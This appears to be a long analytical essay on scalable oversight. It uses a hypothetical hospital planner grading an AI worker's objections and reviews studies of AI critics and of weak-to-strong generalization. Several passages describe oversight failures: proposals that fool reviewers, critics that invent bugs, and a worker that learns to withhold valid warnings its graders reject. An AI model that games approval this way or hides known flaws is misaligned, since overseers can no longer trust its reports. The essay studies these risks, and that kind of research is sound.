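He defended a version of this claim in the discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposes building AI systems that help with alignment research. One commenter objected that choosing proposals because they look promising to human reviewers also rewards proposals that fool the reviewers. Another illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and only $2^{100}$ of them are correct, a random promising proposal has a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of being correct. But authors don't pick proposals at random. One reply was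 that, by the same reasoning, almost everything human researchers write would be wrong.

Leike distinguished two claims. The stronger, which he thinks is unlikely to be true, is that people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. His weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Saunders and colleagues have tested this in part by showing people AI-written critiques. Leike adds that wrongly accepting a proposal is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, since more computing power can produce more proposals.

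Wrongly rejecting an objection tends to do more harm than wrongly accepting one. A planner who wrongly accepts an objection usually loses some time, but one who wrongly rejects the warning about the pharmacy may never hear about that flaw again unless the worker tries again with better evidence. The hospital could therefore tolerate a planner who sometimes approves a needless delay, but not one who recognizes only the easy objections.

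### What a planner could check

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the same proposal, is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and treats conceptual research as a separate case. Objections to plans also vary in how readily people can evaluate them. The examples in the table are invented, and the times are rough guesses for a planner who can reach the relevant staff.

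| Objection | Example | What the planner would check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date conflict | The old database goes off on Friday, but the plan copies the last records from it on Monday | The two dates in the plan | 1 minute |
| Missing dependency | The pharmacy's dosage check still reads from the old database | The log entry, then a call to the pharmacy | 10 minutes |
| Wrong cost figure | The budget treats a supplier's weekly fee as a monthly one | The supplier's quote and the multiplication | 20 minutes |
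| Poor record of similar projects | Seven of nine hospitals that moved in one weekend had to reopen their old systems | The nine reports, how the worker chose them, and how similar the hospitals are | 2 or 3 days |
| Forecast of staff behaviour | After the first outage, nurses will keep private paper lists | Interviews with nurses and a trial on one ward | Several weeks |
| Mistaken goal | The hospital should repair the old database instead of replacing it | The facts behind the argument, then the hospital's priorities | No fixed time |

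The date conflict, the missing dependency and the wrong cost figure can each be shown with evidence that is easy to check. A planner could miss all three when writing the plan and still recognize each within half an hour once an objection points it out, so a planner's skill at planning doesn't much limit their ability to recognize flaws like these.

The planner's judgment may still limit the score. Under MONA, the planner has to estimate how much an objection improves the project's prospects, and a log entry doesn't show how serious the missing dependency is. The planner might believe that pharmacists can easily do the dosage checks by hand, without knowing that only one pharmacist works at weekends. They would then recognize the flaw but still give the objection a low score. The worker could help by attaching the weekend rota.

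The planner can check only part of the record of similar projects. They can confirm what happened at each of the nine hospitals, but those nine cases can't rule out that the worker left out 20 others where the move went smoothly. The planner could reduce this problem by choosing the comparison group first, for example every hospital in the region that moved its records in the past five years, and then checking a few at random.

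The forecast about nurses can't be proved before the move, but parts of it may be. For example, the worker could show that finding a patient's allergies takes 40 seconds in the new system and three seconds on a paper list. That doesn't prove that nurses will keep paper lists, but the planner can check it instead of relying only on their intuition about nurses. Other objections rest on dozens of steps that are each easy to check but would take too long to check together. Debate between AI systems is one proposal for narrowing such arguments down to a single disputed step.

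An objection to the goal may include facts the planner can check, such as the cost of repairing the old database. The rest depends on what the hospital should value, for example whether a year of uninterrupted care is worth more than a modern system. Two competent planners could agree on all the facts and still score the objection 0.9 and 0.1, and no log or invoice from the worker would settle which score was right.

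## Have trained critics found errors that humans missed?

Trained critics have found errors that people missed in summaries, computer code and published mathematics. A *critic* is a model trained or prompted to find flaws in an answer, program or plan. The hospital's worker therefore acts as a critic whenever it objects. How much these findings weaken the argument for a ceiling depends on what each critic learned from and who decided that its complaints were right.

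### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries that each covered one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. The models learned to imitate criticisms written by paid labellers. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

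No reward depended on whether people approved a critique, so this was not approval grading. But the labellers did judge some of the model's critiques, and the model learned to predict which ones they would find helpful.

The researchers then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a new set of summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone. Minor flaws increased the most, but the number of serious flaws also rose.

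Labellers who see eight criticisms might accept bad ones. To test this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time when they were shown criticisms to help them, and 27% of the time when they weren't. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted labellers. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the ones people wrote alone.

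Labellers who had the model's help found more flaws than people find unaided, which is the lowest of the four standards. The experiment couldn't show a critic finding real flaws that people reject even when shown them, because a criticism counted only if a labeller had written or adopted it. Saunders and colleagues also thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written, since it had learned only by imitation. The model probably helped mainly by being thorough. The task wasn't very hard, and people took at most about ten minutes over it, but they still overlooked flaws that they accepted once the model pointed them out.

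### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this with the *generator-discriminator-critique gap*, which compares three abilities on one scale. Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question:

- $G$ is the average quality of an answer picked at random.
- $D$ is the average quality when the model picks the answer it considers less likely to contain a flaw. In this role the model is a discriminator.
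- $C$ is the average quality when the choice depends on the model's critiques. A person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the less damaging critique wins.

The most important comparison for objections is

$$\text{CD gap} = D - C$$

As a made-up example, if the discriminator's picks are right 65% of the time and the critique-based picks 58%, the CD gap is 7 percentage points. A positive gap means the model is better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining the difference to a person.

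The gap was positive for summaries and didn't shrink as the models grew. It was also positive for small logic puzzles like the hospital's schedule of Friday and Monday moves, even though a critique there only has to name one violated clause. It was negative for six-digit addition and a reading test.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model is withholding a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognize a labeller's writing style and associate it with mistakes. The hospital's worker could similarly learn that subgoals written late in the evening are often bad, without identifying what is wrong with any of them. It would then have little to put in an objection for the planner to approve.

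### Bugs that the graders had planted

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, did learn from human approval. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors rate critiques of code, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward when training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4.

For most of the training data, however, these contractors already knew of a bug in the code, an advantage that the hospital's planner lacks. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

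A contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has found it, even if they are bad at finding bugs in other people's code. The recognition rate for that bug should therefore be close to 1. A planner who grades objections on approval alone has no known flaw to check them against, and has to work out whether each alleged flaw is real.

Giving contractors a known bug to look for seems to have made a large difference. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code, which is closer to grading objections to a real plan, the critics were much worse at criticizing both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4, rather than people, evaluated the critics in that comparison. The researchers suspect that the ratings were too inconsistent to learn from, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better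 when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT was trained on code with inserted bugs, and it caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

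On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of discovery than it sounds, because a person had already caught every bug in that test set. (The 63% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) is a different result, a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques that happened to come out almost the same.)

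A better test of discovery used answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, other contractors read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second contractors who saw no critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that it had picked out. Nobody knew which of these answers really had problems either, so a persuasive critique could have convinced a contractor of a problem that wasn't there.

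One of CriticGPT's critiques identified an error that a reader can confirm in seconds. A program was supposed to block access to files outside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder. For example, the program would allow access to files in "/safedir2". The same critique exaggerated the severity of some other problems.

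CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers, and OpenAI says trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing these false reports. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's own and were about as comprehensive. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to those written by an unaided person in 60.4% of comparisons. A planner could likewise delete the worker's weak objections, but only if they can identify them.

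The experiments also support part of the argument for a ceiling. Reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could mention them, but training rarely rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded its worker mostly for spotting clashing dates might stop hearing about understaffed wards.

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The study therefore didn't find a simple gap between detecting and explaining flaws, and a discriminator's verdict is an incomplete measure of how well a model could explain a flaw.

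In a test on harder code, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find difficult pairs but used little computation on each critique.

Their other tests mostly used short pieces of code, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines. A plan's worst flaw may also be spread out, like the conflicting patient records in the hospital's plan.

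### A reviewer in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. By December 2025, the reviewer was in use on real software. It reads proposed changes to a program and comments on possible bugs. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the rest of the program and run code.

The team wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit was greater than the expected cost. They expressed the value of a comment as

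$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $C_{\text{human verification}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a wrong one. Shortening these costs to $S$, $V$ and $F$, a comment is worth making when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

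Suppose checking any objection takes the hospital's planner one hour, and a false alarm wastes three more. If a correct warning about the pharmacy would save 200 hours of work, the warning is worth raising at any probability above about 2%. If a second backup would save at most one hour, it isn't worth requesting even if the worker is certain to be right.

This rule would keep the pharmacy warning and drop the quibble, because it depends on whether an objection is correct and how much it matters, regardless of what the planner thinks of it. But a hospital couldn't use the rule directly as a reward, because nobody knows for certain at the time of grading which objections are correct.

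*Precision* is the share of a critic's complaints that are right, and *recall* is the share of all real flaws that it reports. The team gave up some recall for higher precision because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. As a result, a lack of complaints from such a reviewer is even weaker evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

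When the reviewer commented on a code change inside OpenAI, the author changed the code in response 52.7% of the time. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Both figures measure approval more than whether the comments were correct, since an author can make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real bug for later.

The reviewer commented on 36% of changes that Codex had written entirely. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The lower figure could mean that the reviewer makes more mistakes about machine-written code, or that people find comments harder to judge when they didn't write the code, but the percentages alone don't show which.

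Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, using problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. Even with little compute, the new reviewer found a large share of them. They acknowledge that this test set contains only issues humans had already identified. If the reviewer finds something new, the test can't show whether the finding is correct.

Such a test could miss real flaws in the hospital's plan. The plan has ten, and the planner accepts seven of them when shown. If those seven became the test set, a worker that found only them would score 100%, the same as a worker that found all ten. A worker that found five of the seven and all three of the others would score only 71%, even though it had found eight real flaws, one more than the first worker.

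There is some evidence that people at first reject valid comments. In a talk with the same title as the team's post, Trębacz (2025) said that several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after about an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Those bugs fell between two of the four standards, because she didn't accept them when first shown but did after more time. She also said that experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments struggled to judge them when the code wasn't their own.

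If her first impressions had been the reviewer's training scores, it would have learned to stop making some of its most useful comments.

### Mistakes in published research

Critics have since found errors that authors and expert reviewers missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They prompted the model without training it further, and ran it a second time to remove false alarms. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers. The researchers themselves checked these and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

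Most of the mistakes were minor, though Bianchi and colleagues considered 86 of them potentially substantive. In one paper, the model found a dataset described as 100 times larger than it was. Peer reviewers working unaided had presumably missed these mistakes. But when the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own earlier papers, the model found only 60% of them.

*When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes a much more serious error, which Google's Gemini model found in a cryptography preprint while acting as a hostile reviewer. In the preprint, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had announced a celebrated result about very short proofs that a computer can check quickly. They accepted that the error was real, didn't know how to fix it and withdrew their main claim. They were about as well placed as anyone to find the error themselves, but they recognized it only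 after the model had pointed it out.

Critics have also found errors in mathematics that other AI systems had already checked. Nie, Ye and colleagues built a system called OSVerify (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026). One part divides a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. Another part then judges each alleged error many times and classifies it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

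OSVerify found significant mistakes in all 11 preprints in a set of mathematics papers from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. OpenAI's internal models had missed the mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after corrections. Nie and colleagues, who describe this review, do not report how many alleged errors the experts dismissed.

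*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds a case about the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found no error in an early draft of a proof. OSVerify then found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. The earlier checks were weak evidence that the proof was sound, perhaps because the models tended to miss the same kinds of errors.

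Nie and colleagues measured false alarms in separate tests, using a weaker model and problems with known solutions. When limited to rejecting at most 5% of correct solutions, the system rejected 58.0% of wrong solutions to research-level problems. That figure rose to 62.3% after they trained the part of the system that judges alleged errors, using labels from a model with access to reference answers. More than a third of the wrong solutions still got through. The researchers also chose the rejection cutoff using the test problems, so the system might do worse on new ones.

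The same tests support the idea that checking a specific flaw is easier than judging a whole solution. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors one at a time, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The judge was a model, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for a human planner.

Expert reviewers seem to have missed many errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems for testing AI systems. Mathematicians checked every problem, and when Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the set, had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Human reviewers followed up, and 42% of the problems were corrected or removed because of errors, according to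 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). People may have found some of these errors without AI, and the later count may include less serious ones. Even so, the 1-in-20 estimate from unaided experts seems to have been far too low.

A critic and a human expert can each find errors that the other misses. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with an expert on papers about microbes and cancer. No model caught more than one of the four errors that the expert found in how the papers presented their results, but GPT-5 found three that the expert missed. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a hospital would do better to use both the planner and the worker than to replace one with the other.

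### The missing test on plans

Plans are harder to test because they seldom have an answer key or an obvious expert who can confirm a flaw. No published controlled study appears to have tested whether AI critics find real flaws that planners missed in their own plans. The closest work concerns research proposals and manuscripts.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human experts and AI assistants wrote 32 one-page proposals for eight research projects. Four people and two AI reviewers scored each proposal without knowing who had written it. The scores show how good the reviewers thought each proposal was, but not whether they found a particular flaw or whether that flaw was real.

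Two randomized studies concern feedback on research more directly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with 34,340 preprints that tested whether sending authors AI feedback changed their revisions. An author can revise a paper because of a mistaken comment, so revisions alone wouldn't show that the feedback was valid.

The smaller study would come closer to what the hospital needs. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes having 50 students review research and lock in their answers. Some would then see AI feedback, while the rest would keep working alone for the same amount of time. The study would count the major problems students find and the mistaken concerns they raise. A hospital could adapt this by asking its planners to list the flaws in a plan before they see the worker's objections.

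Until someone runs such a test, success in code and mathematics is only a rough guide to planning. It probably carries over best to objections that a planner can check in the same way, such as those about a clash of dates or a missing dependency. Saunders and colleagues doubted that critiques would make every task easier to evaluate. In their example, a proposal for dealing with climate change raises complex economic questions, which lead to further predictions. An objection that nurses will keep private paper lists raises the same kind of difficulty.

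### What confirmed discoveries leave out

A critic's finding counted as a discovery in these studies only if it convinced someone. In the celebrated cases, an expert eventually agreed with the critic. If a critic found a real flaw and the expert rejected it, the study would record a false alarm.

This makes it hard to estimate the recognition rate $h$. Suppose people approve $a$ out of $n$ objections, and every approved objection is valid. If $x$ of the rejected objections are also valid, then

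$$h = \frac{a}{a+x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le n-a$$

The recognition rate could therefore be anywhere from $a/n$ to 1. For example, Bianchi and colleagues rejected 53 of GPT-5's 316 flags. They recognized every valid flag if all 53 were false alarms, but only 83% if all 53 pointed to real mistakes.

| Source of the objections | What counts as approval | Share approved | Possible recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
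| GPT-5 on published AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | A study author confirms the mistake | 83.2% | 83% to 100% |
| OpenAI's code reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | The author changes the code | 52.7% | 53% to 100% |
| CriticGPT on "flawless" answers (McAleese and colleagues) | A contractor agrees that the problem is substantial | 24% | 24% to 100% |

The extremes of these ranges are unlikely. In the last two rows, a person may have recognized a flaw but considered it too small to act on. If people also approved some invalid objections, the recognition rate could be below these ranges. The approval figures can't narrow the ranges, because they don't show how many rejected objections were valid.

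Tests based on naturally occurring errors often have the same problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a test for mathematical critics, built from corrections that authors made to their own preprints. These errors matter in practice, but the authors eventually recognized all of them. Inserted errors avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows they are there, though these errors may be unlike the mistakes that people make naturally.

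Researchers could also give a sample of rejected objections to people with more time or expertise. Trębacz did this informally when she spent an hour on a comment she had thought was wrong. A hospital could ask a pharmacist to reconsider 20 objections that its planner had rejected. If five were valid, the hospital would know that the planner was missing real flaws.

That check works only on objections the worker raised. If the worker has learned from months of low scores not to mention how the new system rounds children's weights, the pharmacist won't find that warning among the 20.

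## Can a model learn to object better than its graders can judge?

If weak-to-strong generalization works for objections, the worker could learn a more accurate rule than the one its planner follows. It might then keep warning about the rounding of children's weights even after the planner has scored such warnings low for months. In that case, the premise that training produces only what it rewards would be false.

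### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment, which they first released in December 2023. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. It then labels a fresh set of examples and makes some mistakes.
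2. They train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, shows where the student ends up between the other two:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{truth}}-A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{truth}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. In a side experiment on recognizing images, the supervisor got 56.6% right, the student 64.2%, and the copy trained on correct answers 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and that copy, or 41.5%. A student that reproduced all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover 0%.

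The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were far larger than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost nothing when it was tiny.

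Students did worst on the third task, reward modelling, which is the closest to grading objections. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. They did somewhat better when Burns and colleagues first trained them on the same conversations without the ratings.

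Even with full recovery on this task, the student wouldn't have surpassed human judgment, because the "correct" labels were people's preferences. The equivalent in the hospital would be a model that perfectly predicts the planner's scores, including the low scores for valid warnings.

### Why the student doesn't simply copy

Burns and colleagues think that a strong model can often do the task before the supervisor labels anything. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing abilities is relevant. The hospital's worker might similarly be able to recognize real flaws already, and need only a rough hint that the planner wants to hear about them.

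EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, compares this to weighing evidence against a prior expectation. The labels are the evidence, and they fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth. But the student's prior may favour the truth far more than it favours those habits.

A model's prior doesn't always override its supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on reward modelling, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers.

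The researchers also tried letting the student trust itself. They trained it towards a mixture of two verdicts:

$$\text{target}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's label}+\alpha\times\text{student's own verdict}$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor labelled an answer 0 and the student predicted 1, the target was 0.75, which is closer to the student's answer. On the language tasks, training this way raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

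A hospital would struggle to copy this method. It forced the student to label half of the examples correct, which suited the researchers' evenly balanced data, but nobody knows what share of a worker's objections is valid. The planner would also be giving the worker's own judgment three quarters of the weight in the verdict.

### Two planners who are right 80% of the time

How much a student can improve on its supervisor depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose two planners each score the same 1,000 objections, of which 500 are valid. Of the valid objections, 200 warn about how staff will behave, such as the one about nurses keeping private paper lists.

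The first planner is careless and wrongly scores one objection in five, whatever it is about. The second is careful but thinks that staff will always follow instructions, and so rejects all 200 warnings about staff and scores everything else correctly. Each planner gives 800 correct scores.

A student can learn to ignore the first planner's mistakes because nothing about an objection predicts whether its score is wrong. If the student goes with the majority of the scores for objections of the same kind, it will be wrong about 6% of the time after seeing five such objections and about 0.04% of the time after seeing 25. Its accuracy can approach 100% as the number of scores grows.

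The second planner's mistakes do form a pattern. The rule "approve valid objections" fits 800 of the 1,000 scores, but "approve valid objections unless they are about staff" fits all of them. More scores strengthen the evidence for this wrong rule, so the student's accuracy approaches 80% overall and 0% on warnings about staff.

| | Careless planner | Planner with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 80% | 80% |
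| Correct scores on valid warnings about staff | 80% | 0% |
| Recognition rate $h$, all valid objections | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False-approval rate $f$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student's accuracy with unlimited scores | 100% | 80% |

The same difference appears if we split a planner's error into two parts. Let $g$ be the score, $\bar g$ the average score for objections of that kind, and $v$ the truth, which is 1 for a valid objection and 0 for an invalid one. Then

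$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g-v)^2\right]=(\bar g-v)^2+\text{Var}(g)$$

For the careless planner, 0.04 of the 0.20 total comes from the average score being wrong and 0.16 from random variation. A student that learns the average score removes the 0.16, and if it rounds 0.8 up to 1 and 0.2 down to 0, it removes the rest. For the planner with a blind spot, the whole 0.20 comes from the average score being wrong, so averaging removes nothing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds a more general theory on a similar split. The theory predicts that a student is more likely to surpass its teacher when it closely approximates the average of the teacher's plausible predictions.

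A student with a strong enough prior could resist the blind spot for a while. Suppose it starts out believing the true rule is a million times more likely than the planner's, and assumes that any score has a 20% chance of being a slip. Each rejection of a valid warning about staff then shifts the odds by a factor of $0.8/0.2=4$ towards the planner's rule. Since $4^{10}$ is about a million, ten rejections would make the two rules about equally likely. Neural networks don't do this calculation, but it suggests that a worker could lose good judgment about a common kind of objection fairly quickly, and keep it longer for a rare kind.

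Burns and colleagues tested a similar contrast on science questions. They made sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. When the mistakes came from a simpler model that the students could reproduce exactly, they barely improved on its accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. This result gives the hospital reason to worry, because a worker that has dealt with the same planner for a year may predict that planner's scores very well, and language models learn from human writing to begin with. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because their students hadn't specifically learned to imitate small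 models. The students may also have seen some of the test material in earlier training, which would make it easier to draw out what they knew.

A planner could reduce the damage by leaving some objections unscored. If the planner with a blind spot declined to score warnings about staff, the worker would have 800 scores, all correct. It would then have to infer what makes a warning about staff valid from scores on other kinds of objections. This kind of generalization is harder, and the evidence on whether models can do it is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that large models often did well on language tasks after training only on easy examples. But when they trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than before.

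### Replications, failures and theory

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with much smaller open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The basic effect therefore looks reliable on these language tasks, though EleutherAI didn't test reward modelling.

EleutherAI's attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed, including retraining the student on its own improved labels and removing suspicious-looking labels. Backing the student's own verdict helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak. Perhaps the ordinary method had already drawn out most of what the student knew. EleutherAI also points out that someone still has to verify that a model has generalized in the right direction, which takes a more reliable signal than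 ordinary human supervision. If a hospital's worker disagrees with the planner, the hospital can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is right.

Students can also end up worse than their supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that this often happens when the data changes between training and use, as it would if a hospital trained a worker on objections to database moves and then asked it to review the closure of a ward. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on data unlike the training data, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Scores from several planners might help a worker in the same way, unless the planners all share the same blind spot.

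Another option is to use the supervisor's labels only where the strong model needs them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to identify questions the strong model can answer, and uses the model's own answers as labels for those. It reports consistent improvements on three benchmarks. In the hospital, such a classifier might keep the planner's low score from counting against a valid warning about nurses. But the planner would no longer be grading that warning, and if the classifier overestimated what the worker could answer, the worker would be training on its own mistakes.

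Theorists have proved that the effect occurs in simplified models. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Oliveira and Paquette study two-layer networks, where the wider network is the stronger one. In their best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. Under other conditions, they find a smaller improvement or none.

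*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. This matches the rise and fall in performance in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

A student can outperform its teacher only if something stops it from copying the teacher exactly. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories give the student an advantage over the teacher, such as more capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or an early end to training. The paper examines whether a student can outperform its teacher without any such advantage. In one of its settings, the student has too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. If a shortage of labels is what keeps a worker from copying its planner, a hospital that collects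 more scores faces a trade-off. More scores help the worker average out the planner's careless mistakes, but they also teach it more precisely what the planner refuses to believe.

### Hints from a weaker model

A planner who can't judge an objection may still give the worker a useful hint, such as "have you thought about the weekend?" Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with language models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The researchers then trained the strong model to answer without the critique the way it would with it.

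They didn't train on every critique. A critique $f$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ had to pass two checks:

$$\text{keep}=r_{\text{out}}(x,\hat y)\times r_{\text{rub}}(x,y,f)$$

The first factor is 1 only if the revised answer $\hat y$ is correct, and the second is 1 only if the critique is relevant and useful. The experiment is therefore a poor test of training on approval alone, because somebody has to know the correct answers. A hospital that copied the filter would keep a planner's hint only if the revised objection was valid, which the hospital can't easily determine. The roles are also reversed, since in the experiment the weaker party criticizes the stronger one, while in the hospital the worker criticizes the planner.

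Training produced modest gains. The strong model's average score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its average score on 121 difficult science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues also tried the critiques without any training. They gave the strong model 16 tries at each instruction task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of the tasks without revising and 90.8% when it revised after a critique. Part of that gain may have come from the second attempt, because the model still solved 88.0% when the researchers reused a critique that, where possible, they had chosen because it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, such critiques removed the benefit entirely.

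### When the worker learns from rewards

Most of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the student sees fixed examples with fixed labels. A worker trained by reinforcement learning instead writes its own objections and learns from their scores.

Random mistakes do limited harm in this setting too. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the program or model that grades answers makes mistakes. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final accuracy, such as when the amount of training is fixed. In one study, a model's score on mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of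 the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

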